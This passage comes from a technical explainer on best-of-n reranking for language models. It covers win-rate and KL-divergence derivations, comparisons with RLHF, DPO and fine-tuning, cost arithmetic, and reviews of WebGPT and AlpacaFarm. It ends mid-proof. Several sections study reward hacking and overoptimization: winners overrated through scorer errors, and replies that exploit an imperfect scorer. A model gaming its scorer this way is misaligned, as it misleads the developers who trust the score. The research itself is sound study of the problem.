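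The winner's average percentile is $\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = n/(n+1)$. A reply's percentile is its chance of beating a random reply, so this is also best-of-n's win rate against a random reply. We can also get this result without the integral. If we draw n + 1 replies, give n to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

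That win rate is judged by the score itself. A scorer that assigned every possible text a fixed random number would also reach 94% with 16 candidates. The win rate measures how strongly the system selects, and whether people would agree with the selection depends on how often the score is wrong.

| n | Win rate by the score itself | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations above the mean) |
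|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

The last column assumes that the scores of replies to one prompt follow a normal distribution. Going from 1 candidate to 4 raises the expected top score by about one standard deviation, going from 4 to 16 adds only 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.57. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fitted the expected maximum with $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ for n up to 100 million. Even with 100 million candidates, the formula gives an expected top score only about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean.

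### How far the replies move

The KL divergence from the base model is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the factor $n u^{n-1}$:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. Papers from 2020 onwards quoted this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound.

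A language model writes discrete texts, and each text takes up a stretch of the percentile scale as wide as its probability. The derivation instead treats replies as points on a continuous line. If one text covers everything from the 90th percentile to the top, the formula counts a shift from the 91st percentile to the 99th as a change, although the user receives the same text either way. The exact probability that best-of-n returns a reply is $F^n - F_-^n$, where $F$ is the chance that a random reply scores no higher and $F_-$ is the chance that it scores lower.

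In the earlier example of formal and casual replies, best-of-2 diverges from the original model by 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. With 64 candidates the formula gives 3.17, but the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, the value for a model that always answers formally. The win rate also levels off at 75%, counting ties as half a win, so $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound too.

How much this matters depends on how often the base model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single reply has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 64 candidates and a $\delta$ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. Long open-ended answers rarely come out word for word the same, so the formula should serve well there. It does badly on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", for which they found it far too high with Google's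 Gemma 2 9B at about 20 candidates. They also prove a bound that adapts to the prompt, the average of

$$\log \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the base model gives to the returned reply. This is close to $\log n$ when the reply is rare and close to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the reply turns up in almost every batch.

The correction makes best-of-n look better in comparisons with reinforcement learning. Researchers often make these comparisons by plotting quality against KL divergence, and those who used the formula overestimated how far best-of-n was from the base model.

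### Comparison with KL-penalised training

The target of KL-penalised training, base probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, is what statisticians call an exponentially tilted distribution. Best-of-n can be put in the same form. With $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi_n$ for the distribution of winners,

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x) = n\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{(n-1)\log u}.$$

So best-of-n is itself a tilt, with the log of the percentile in place of the reward and $1/(n-1)$ in place of $\beta$. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, describe best-of-n and tilting as essentially equivalent after an order-preserving transformation of the reward like this one.

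The transformation discards the size of the differences between scores, which an ordinary tilt takes into account. If the scores for a prompt are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tilt raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and moves the model by $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats. With $\beta = 1$, a prompt on which replies hardly differ ($\sigma = 0.1$) moves by 0.005 nats, and a prompt on which they differ a lot ($\sigma = 2$) moves by 2 nats. Best-of-16 moves both by about 1.84 nats. It selects as strongly among nearly equivalent pancake recipes as between a safe dose and a dangerous one. This is a drawback if small differences in score are mostly noise, and an advantage if the scorer's ranking is right but its scale is wrong. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by an ordinary tilt whose $\beta$ is proportional to the spread of scores on the prompt and shrinks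 as n grows. The approximation holds only under strong assumptions.

The tilt has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model. If the scores are normally distributed, the largest possible gain is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. At the divergences in the table, this is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 for n = 4, 16 and 64, compared with 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 for best-of-n. Best-of-n therefore achieves a little over 90% of the gain possible with perfect training at the same divergence.

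It does better still if the goal is to win comparisons. Gui and colleagues looked for the distribution with the highest win rate at each KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average percentile, the answer is a tilt with the percentile itself as the reward, proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the strength. Its win rate is

$$\frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}.$$

At the same divergence as best-of-2, this optimum wins about 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. This gap of just under one percentage point is the largest for any n.

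The proof assumes that rewards never tie and that replies form a continuum, which is reasonable for long answers but not for short factual ones, such as the capital of France. It also uses the reward to decide which reply wins. The result covers the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but not which replies each method returns. In a toy model with three possible replies, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the optimal tilt could return them in quite different proportions while offering almost the same win rate for the same divergence. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of what a user would notice. In their experiments, Gui and colleagues saw large changes in reply length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

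Best-of-n is near-optimal in divergence, but other methods can need fewer draws. A system could instead keep drawing until a candidate passes a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share $w$ of the base model's replies pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average and has a win rate of $1 - w/2$ and a divergence of $\log(1/w)$. Matching the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 takes 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but it moves the model by 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. The developer also has to know which score corresponds to the right percentile on each prompt, and a reward model with an arbitrary zero point does not provide this.

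### When do the two distributions converge?

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger-sounding result, that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as replies get longer. They consider replies of $m$ tokens (words or word fragments), allow a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, and set $n = e^{m\delta}$. The KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by $m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows.

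In their setting, a reply's score depends only on how often each token appears in it. If replies are $m$ tokens long, a batch of $e^{m\delta}$ replies will probably contain any given mix of tokens whose probability is at least about $e^{-m\delta}$. These are the mixes whose KL divergence from the base model's usual mix is at most $\delta$ nats per token. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring mix within that range. KL-constrained training maximizes the score over the same range, so both methods produce the same mix.

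The theorem relies on two assumptions that no real system meets. The model must draw every token independently from one fixed distribution, and the reward must be a sum of separate rewards for each token. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of medical advice, so the value of a reply is not such a sum. The required n also grows exponentially with length. A 500-token reply requires about 150 candidates at 0.01 nats per token, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at 0.1. Even if the per-token difference goes to zero, the total difference can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the reply's length.

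In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (October 2026), Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, though the reward must still be a sum of local terms. They also found that, for a single draw, the two distributions are identical only if the scores have a maximum $b$ and the probability of scoring below $l$ is $e^{\beta(l-b)/(n-1)}$. This fits the form of best-of-n above, because it makes the log of the percentile a linear function of the score. Normally distributed scores do not satisfy this condition.

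Some evidence suggests that best-of-n also matches the tilt closely in cases the theorems don't cover. Yang and colleagues generated random base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. But random rewards lack the systematic patterns in a reward model's scores, so this is weak evidence about real replies.

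### Replies that the base model rarely writes

Because the factor $n u^{n-1}$ is never larger than n, best-of-n cannot make any reply more than n times as likely as before. A reply that the base model never writes stays at zero, however highly the scorer would have rated it. (The tilted distribution also leaves zeros at zero, but a small $\beta$ can multiply a rare reply's probability by far more than n.)

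Choosing among n candidates is unlikely to find a very rare reply unless n is very large. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the best reply has a probability of one in 10,000. The chance that it appears is 0.6% with 64 candidates and still under 10% with 1,000. The divergence from the base model levels off early and starts to rise again only when n approaches 10,000 and the system begins to find that reply. In this example, a developer who saw quality level off at n = 50 might wrongly conclude that the base model had nothing better to offer, although generating enough candidates to find the better reply would be impractical.

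One way around this is to select in stages. In blockwise best-of-n, the system generates n versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there. With ten blocks and four versions of each, it generates only as much text as best-of-4, but the bound on its divergence is ten times as large. That bound is 6.4 nats, higher than for best-of-1,000. The system can therefore build replies that the model would almost never produce in a single sample. However, the scorer must be able to evaluate unfinished replies.

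### How varied are the candidates?

Selection also achieves little when the candidates are nearly the same, because the winner's expected score is the base model's average plus the spread $\sigma$ times the figure in the last column of the table. With 16 candidates, a change of settings that adds 0.1 to the spread raises the winner's expected score as long as it lowers the average by less than 0.18. With 64 candidates, the limit is 0.23. A higher temperature can therefore improve the selected reply even if it makes single replies worse on average, provided that the added variety is in quality and not just in wording.

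Recent work suggests that language models' replies vary little. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), Jiang and colleagues tested models on 26,000 open-ended queries and found that each model repeated itself and that different models resembled one another even more. Using a second model to write some of the candidates may therefore add less variety than one would hope. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites several studies in which variety was lowest in models with extensive post-training, which are the models developers usually rerank.

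The preference data may be part of the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes the loss of variety to annotators who favour familiar, typical text, a bias the model then learns in training. The scorers may have the same bias, since Jiang and colleagues also found that model judges and reward models favour the most common outputs. If so, the base model seldom writes an unusual reply, and the scorer marks it down when it does.

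Asking for the candidates differently seems to make them more varied. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared independent sampling with two alternatives on equal budgets. The model either listed all n candidates in a single pass or wrote them one after another with the earlier ones in view. Both alternatives produced more varied candidates of comparable quality. A related technique, verbalized sampling, has the model list several replies with a probability for each. But none of these alternatives produces independent draws, so the formulas for the win rate and the divergence no longer apply, and a developer would have to measure both.

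Reranking must narrow the range of replies to a single prompt, but its effect on the variety a user sees across prompts could be small. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), the ratio of distinct words to total words in Llama-3.1-8B's output rose slightly under best-of-2, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermarking scheme and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. But best-of-2 moves a model by at most 0.19 nats, and the ratio also tends to rise when replies get shorter, so these results are weak evidence about a system that draws 64 candidates.

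## When is reranking better than fine-tuning?

Reranking adds computation to every query, while fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once and adds little to each reply. Developers therefore have good reason to rerank if they have few queries, can't access the model's weights or are still changing the objectives, and to fine-tune if they have heavy traffic and settled objectives. It is less clear which method gives better replies, because the experiments disagree and much depends on how good the scores are.

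| | Reranking | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Comparisons for a reward model, or a ready-made scorer | Good example replies | Comparisons |
| Access to weights | Not needed | Needed, or a fine-tuning service | Needed, or a fine-tuning service |
| Cost before launch | The scorer | A training run | A training run, plus a reward model for RLHF |
| Cost per query | n replies and n scores | One reply | One reply |
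| Speed of reply | Waits for the slowest candidate and the scorer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New balance between objectives | New weights in the utility | New examples and a new run | Usually a new run |

RLHF starts from the same reward model as reranking, so a developer who chooses reranking skips the RLHF training run but still needs the same comparisons. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT, and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons. Comparisons can be fairly cheap. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report a one-time cost of $3,000 for crowdworkers' preferences on 10,000 instructions, or 30 cents each. Example replies usually cost more, and Liu, Shi and Sun add that qualities such as tone and harmlessness are hard to express as one correct reply. A developer who already has a suitable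 scorer, or a test that checks the answer, needs no new data to start reranking.

Reranking also works on models whose weights are private. *SuperCoder* (2025), which studies language models that rewrite assembly code to run faster, reports best-of-n results for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and an open model.

The system can generate all n candidates at once, so best-of-16 need not take 16 times as long as a single reply. But it has to wait for the longest candidate and then for the scores before it can choose a reply and show the user any of it. A fine-tuned model can start displaying its answer immediately.

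The biggest practical advantage of reranking may be that a developer can change their mind. When preferences change, a trained model needs retraining, whereas best-of-n needs only an updated reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. If each objective has its own scorer, even that is unnecessary, because the developer can simply edit the weights in the sum. Training on a weighted sum requires a new run for each choice of weights, an objection that Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, raise against the usual approach. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible settings. A reranker can offer all of them with the same three scorers. (Some training methods avoid the 66 runs by giving the model the weights as part of its input.)

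### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $20,000, a reply costs $0.002 and a score costs $0.0002. Best-of-16 then costs 16 × $0.0022 = $0.0352 per query, which is $0.0332 more than a single reply. Training pays for itself after about 600,000 queries. In general, if training costs $F$, a reply $c_r$ and a score $c_s$, the break-even number of queries is

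$$\frac{F}{(n-1)\,c_r + n\,c_s}.$$

| n | Extra cost per query | Queries until training pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.0068 | 2.9 million |
| 16 | $0.0332 | 600,000 |
| 64 | $0.1388 | 144,000 |

At a million queries a day, the training run breaks even with best-of-16 in under 15 hours. At 1,000 a day it takes about 20 months, by which time the developer will probably want a newer base model and will have to train again. With reranking, the developer can keep the same scorers, although a reward model may be less reliable on the new model's replies than on the kind it was trained on.

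The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good replies, and it leaves out the reward model, which costs the same for reranking and RLHF. It also assumes that training doesn't change the length of replies, but it often does. In AlpacaFarm, the average reply had 278 characters before reinforcement learning and 637 afterwards. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, presumably by mistake.) If cost rises in proportion to length, a reply from the trained model costs $0.0046 and break-even moves to about 650,000 queries. Best-of-16 also returned longer replies, averaging 570 characters, but this doesn't raise its cost, because the developer pays for all 16 candidates and their average length is unchanged.

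Extra computation is sometimes better used to run a larger model than to generate more candidates. Nakano and colleagues compared the two options at fixed computation budgets and found that some reranking was usually worthwhile, "but not too much". For their main tests, they chose three efficient combinations, which were best-of-4 for a model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for one with 175 billion.

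### Stopping weak candidates early

A system can reduce the cost by not finishing every candidate. Speculative rejection, a method from 2024, scores incomplete candidates and drops those with the lowest scores. Suppose the system writes the first quarter of 16 replies, keeps the best four and finishes only those. It generates as much text as seven full replies (16 × ¼ + 4 × ¾). At the prices above, and with 20 scores instead of 16, a query costs $0.018, about half as much as full best-of-16. Training then recovers its cost only after 1.25 million queries.

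Scoring a reply before it is complete is risky because the opening may not show how good the rest will be. An answer about ibuprofen that begins by asking which tablets the user takes might look weak after two sentences and still turn out to be the best candidate. Reward models are usually trained on complete replies, so their scores for fragments are less trustworthy.

Rho and Lee instead reduce the number of candidates generated. Their system draws candidates in small batches and returns a reply as soon as a batch contains an acceptable one. With batches of four and a limit of 16, it draws 4.3 candidates on average if each has a 50% chance of passing. If the chance is 5%, it draws about 12, and the user may wait for four rounds of generation. The saving is therefore largest on easy prompts, where reranking matters least. The method also needs a threshold that means the same thing on every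 prompt, which Rho and Lee's "outside option" is meant to provide. They tested the method on film reviews with a 270-million-parameter model and used a sentiment classifier in place of human preferences, so it is unclear how much time it would save in a chat product.

### What happened when researchers compared them

An early comparison by Nakano and colleagues favoured reranking. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then used the same reward model either to pick the best of 64 answers or to train the model further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers 68% of the time, but preferred single answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than reranking alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the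 human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, which a model that only imitates the demonstrators would struggle to achieve.

Best-of-64 used far more compute per question, because it generated 64 answers for each one that the other model wrote. Nakano and colleagues suggest further reasons for the gap. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more web pages and judge in hindsight which had been useful, an advantage that a chatbot without a browser would not have. The reward model was also trained mostly on fine-tuned and reranked answers, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning. They also warn that the gap they first saw between the fine-tuned model and reinforcement learning shrank considerably when they tuned the fine-tuned model carefully, so a badly tuned starting point can make any later step look better than it is.

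Two years later, Dubois and colleagues got the opposite order. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example replies, then collected preferences between pairs of the fine-tuned model's replies to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers compared each system's replies to 805 test instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003, so the win rates are against Davinci003 rather than the base model.

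| System | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 55.1% | 46.8% |

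PPO's lead over best-of-1024 among human judges is 4.4 percentage points, a little under two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Best-of-16 reached 51%, so the other 1,008 candidates seem to have added nothing. Some of the gains from PPO and reranking may come from longer replies, which the crowdworkers tended to prefer.

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. Best-of-1024 started from that fine-tuned model, so the experiment is not evidence that reranking can replace supervised fine-tuning. It does suggest that reranking can help more than adding fine-tuning examples, since increasing their number from 10,000 to 52,000 did not improve results with human judges.

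### How noisy labels changed the winner

The ranking of methods in AlpacaFarm also depended on the noise in the preference labels. Dubois and colleagues trained systems on preferences from three sources: crowdworkers, 13 simulated annotators with 25% of their answers flipped at random, and GPT-4 with a single prompt. With labels from the crowdworkers or the noisy simulation, win rates rose and then fell as the systems optimised harder. With GPT-4's labels, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO.

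GPT-4 annotated far more consistently than people did. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulation and 0.10 for GPT-4. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which scores some replies too highly, and that a search over many candidates finds those replies. If so, a developer with more consistent labels can rerank more candidates.

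The GPT-4 result is less reassuring because GPT-4, with the same prompt, also judged the finished replies, so any bias in its judgments would have raised both the training score and the final one. A separate test with human judges gives better evidence that consistency matters. PPO trained on GPT-4's labels won 50% of comparisons with Davinci003, while PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, slightly less than the fine-tuned model it started from. PPO trained on human labels did best, at 55%.

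### Newer comparisons

*SuperCoder* covers making programs faster, a task on which the score is much harder to get wrong because a computer can run each program and time it. The paper used PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model. With a single attempt per program, the trained model made programs 1.46 times as fast on average. The untrained model came close to that with best-of-8. The trained model reached 1.93 with best-of-8, so training and selection both helped on this task.

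In WebGPT, by contrast, reinforcement learning added little to reranking. A likely explanation is that both methods relied on the same learned reward model, so its mistakes affected both, whereas a measured running time contains fewer mistakes. Which method does better still varies when the scores are learned. In the 2026 tests of LARA by Chittepu and colleagues, the retrained Safe RLHF model did better than best-of-20.

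No method is best in every case, and these experiments differ so much in task, model, number of candidates and tuning that their results cannot show which method will work best in a new one. A developer who already has a reward model can try best-of-16 in an afternoon to find out whether the score is worth training on.

### Which method learns more from the same data?

Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare reranking with supervised fine-tuning in theory. In their model, a reply is a string of $T$ bits that is either right or wrong. Fine-tuning trains the model on $D$ prompts with correct replies. Reranking trains a scorer on $D$ replies from the base model, each marked right or wrong.

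Suppose first that the correct rule is among those that the model can learn, and that the examples contain no errors. The shortfall from perfect accuracy is then at most, leaving out constants,

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{d \log T}{D}, \qquad \text{reranking: } \frac{d\, T \log D}{D \cdot \big(-\log(1-\alpha)\big)}.$$

$d$ measures how complicated the set of learnable rules is, and $\alpha$ is the coverage, meaning that the base model writes a correct reply to every prompt with probability at least $\alpha$. The bound for reranking applies when only the last bit of the reply counts. For replies of $T = 500$ bits, $T$ is about 80 times $\log T$, so reranking can need far more data than fine-tuning. If the whole reply has to be right, $\log T$ replaces $T$ in the bound and most of this disadvantage disappears.

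Reranking can do better than fine-tuning when the correct rule is not among the learnable ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each bit from the correct bits before it, but in use the model has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which one of the learnable rules always gets the final answer right, but fine-tuning picks another that never does. Reranking avoids this failure as long as coverage is good. Random variation in the example replies can also make the amount of data fine-tuning needs grow in proportion to reply length, while reranking needs the same amount at any length.

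Somerstep and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning for tasks that the model can learn exactly and reranking for the rest. Their examples of fine-tuning failing are specially constructed, so they prove that it can fail but not that it often does. In the theory, a complete correct reply and a right-or-wrong mark also count as one piece of data each, although the mark is usually much easier to obtain.

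Reranking depends heavily on coverage, the probability $\alpha$ that the base model gives a right answer. The proof uses $\log D / (-\log(1-\alpha))$ candidates, where $D$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is about 13 candidates if the base model is right half the time, 87 if it is right one time in ten and over 900 if it is right one time in a hundred. A little fine-tuning first can therefore greatly reduce the number of candidates needed. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned before reranking in the 2021 experiment on school maths problems that inspired the theory. In that experiment, reranking overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew.

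### Does fine-tuning avoid the errors in the score?

Reinforcement learning on a reward model does not avoid scoring errors, since it maximises the same imperfect score. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO deteriorates in much the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

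They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the models moved further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. When $\beta$ was low enough to allow a lot of movement, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

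The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not solve the problem, so the models were not just learning to write more. GPT-4 was the judge, so some of the decline could reflect its biases, but the same pattern appeared with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and with another dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

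This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on how the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected replies have changed relative to each other. The model can reduce the loss by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability has to go to other replies, including some that no annotator compared. Rafailov and colleagues saw the probability of preferred replies fall during training, though summaries could still improve up to a point.

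Reranking can do less harm here, because best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as before. It is also easier to undo. A developer who sees that best-of-64 selects too strongly can switch to best-of-8 at once, whereas a developer with an overtrained model has to go back to an earlier saved version, if there is one, or train again. Choosing the right version requires a separate evaluation, because Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between DPO's training loss and the win rate.

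*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model is not always the best one for RLHF. A developer who switches from reranking to training should therefore test the scorer again as a training reward.

### Training for several objectives at once

Training a model on one objective can make it much worse on others. Agnihotri and colleagues trained versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for helpfulness, humour or harmlessness alone, then scored their replies to 2,000 prompts on all three. They also tested methods that train for all three together, including the earlier PARM and their own MOPO.

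| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO maximises replies' win rate on a main objective while keeping their win rates on the other objectives above set minimums. This resembles LARA's safety budget, except that MOPO changes the model's weights. According to the paper's abstract, MOPO "Pareto-dominates" its rivals, meaning that it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. But PARM scores higher on harmlessness in this test, so MOPO does not dominate it here. PARM also lets the user set the balance between objectives when asking for a reply, which a single MOPO model does not.

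Developers rarely know which minimum scores are achievable, so the practical version of MOPO sets each minimum to a fraction of the model's score from a little earlier in training. This keeps the scores from falling too far at once, but it does not guarantee that the model meets a standard the developer chose in advance.

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds up DPO-style losses, one for each objective, and lets their weights vary during training. Its abstract reports a 28.5% improvement over the best existing methods. But the weights come from the probabilities the model gives to the words in the training replies, so an objective counts for more when the model is more confident. That confidence doesn't measure how important the objective is, and a developer who cares most about safety would have no reason to want safety to count for less whenever the model is unsure.

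Neither study compares its method with reranking on the same scores. The comparison would be useful because a reranker with three scorers could try every balance in the table without any training.

### Training the model to answer as best-of-n would

A developer can also try to get the quality of reranking while generating only one reply. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that several research groups have trained models to match best-of-n for this reason.

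The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the winners of best-of-n, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists among the uses of reward models in training. In AlpacaFarm, this raised the win rate with human judges from 44.3% to only 45.7%, while reranking reached 50.7%.

Fine-tuning on winners brings the model $\pi$ closer to the best-of-n distribution $\pi_n$ by reducing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi)$. This measure heavily penalises a model that cannot produce the winners, but it is fairly tolerant of a model that also writes replies that best-of-n would have thrown away. Variational best-of-n, a method from 2024, reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n)$ instead, which is strict about the bad replies. Since $\pi_n = n\,u^{n-1}\pi_0$, where $u$ is a reply's percentile among the base model's replies and $\pi_0$ is the base model,

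$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u(x,y)] - \log n.$$

The last term is a constant. Dividing the rest by $n-1$ and reversing the sign gives the objective to maximise, averaged over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log u(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

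This is ordinary KL-penalised training with the log of the percentile as the reward. The developer can estimate $u$ by sampling the base model's replies to each training prompt and counting how many score lower than the reply being rewarded. A reply at the 1st percentile has a reward of −4.6, one at the 50th −0.69 and one at the 99th −0.01. Avoiding bad replies therefore raises the reward a lot, while turning a very good reply into the best one raises it very little.

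BOND, which Google DeepMind researchers also published in 2024, combines both directions of the KL divergence. Gui and colleagues developed BoNBoN for the same purpose because they had proved that best-of-n offers a nearly optimal trade-off between win rate and divergence. In their experiments, BoNBoN achieved high win rates and changed other features of the replies less than competing training methods did.

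If the imitation succeeds, the cost per query in the example above falls from $0.0352 to $0.002. But the utility and n are now fixed, so changing the balance between safety and helpfulness requires another training run. Fine-tuning also builds the scorer's errors into the weights, so a model that matched best-of-16 perfectly would return each overrated reply just as often. And because no scorer checks replies before the user sees them, a safety filter can't block a bad one unless the developer adds it back.

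It would be sensible to rerank while the objectives are still changing, study which replies win, and train only once the utility no longer needs fixing. Developers have used selection in training. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on selected replies, and Somerstep and colleagues call best-of-n a crucial ingredient of DeepSeek's models. It is less clear how current products use it for live queries, because Lambert mentions "Pro" tiers without identifying any products, scorers or values of n, and the detailed accounts of WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow are from 2021 and 2022.

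### Training a model whose replies will be reranked

If the developer intends to keep reranking, the best model to sample from may be one whose average reply is worse. Suppose one model always writes replies worth 0.6, while another writes replies worth 0.9 a fifth of the time and 0.3 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the steady model, because its average is 0.6 against 0.42. But under best-of-16 with a perfect scorer, the steady model still returns replies worth 0.6, while the erratic model returns replies worth 0.88 on average. Nakano and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, and in 2021 they suggested adapting its objective to reranking.

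Several methods now do this by maximising the expected score of the best of $k$ replies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\max_{i} r(x,y_i)\Big].$$

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes several versions. One draws $k$ replies and rewards only the best. Another rewards the best reply by its lead over the second-best, which is how much the batch's top score would drop without it. InfAlign (2024) converts scores to percentiles, adjusts them for the selection method the developer plans to use, and then applies standard KL-penalised training.

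These methods make the model dependent on its reranker. In the example, if a developer later turned off reranking to save money, the model's average reply would be worth 0.42. The methods also strengthen the incentive to risk replies that might exploit errors in an imperfect scorer, because a reply that gets an undeserved high score once in sixteen attempts can be selected, and the other fifteen attempts then have no effect on the result.

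## Why is the winning candidate usually overrated?

The candidate with the highest score is usually overrated because best-of-n selects for errors in the score as well as for quality. A reply can come first because it is very good or because the scorer rated it too high, and most winners come first partly for both reasons.

Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. If several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder probably estimated too high and overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. The optimizer's curse is an even closer match, because it concerns a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option is worth less on average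 than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors on any given option average zero.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example and gives a short proof. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option and trusts its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54.

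For the proof, let $a$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true quality. Since $U(a) \ge U(b)$ and $Q(a) \le Q(b)$,

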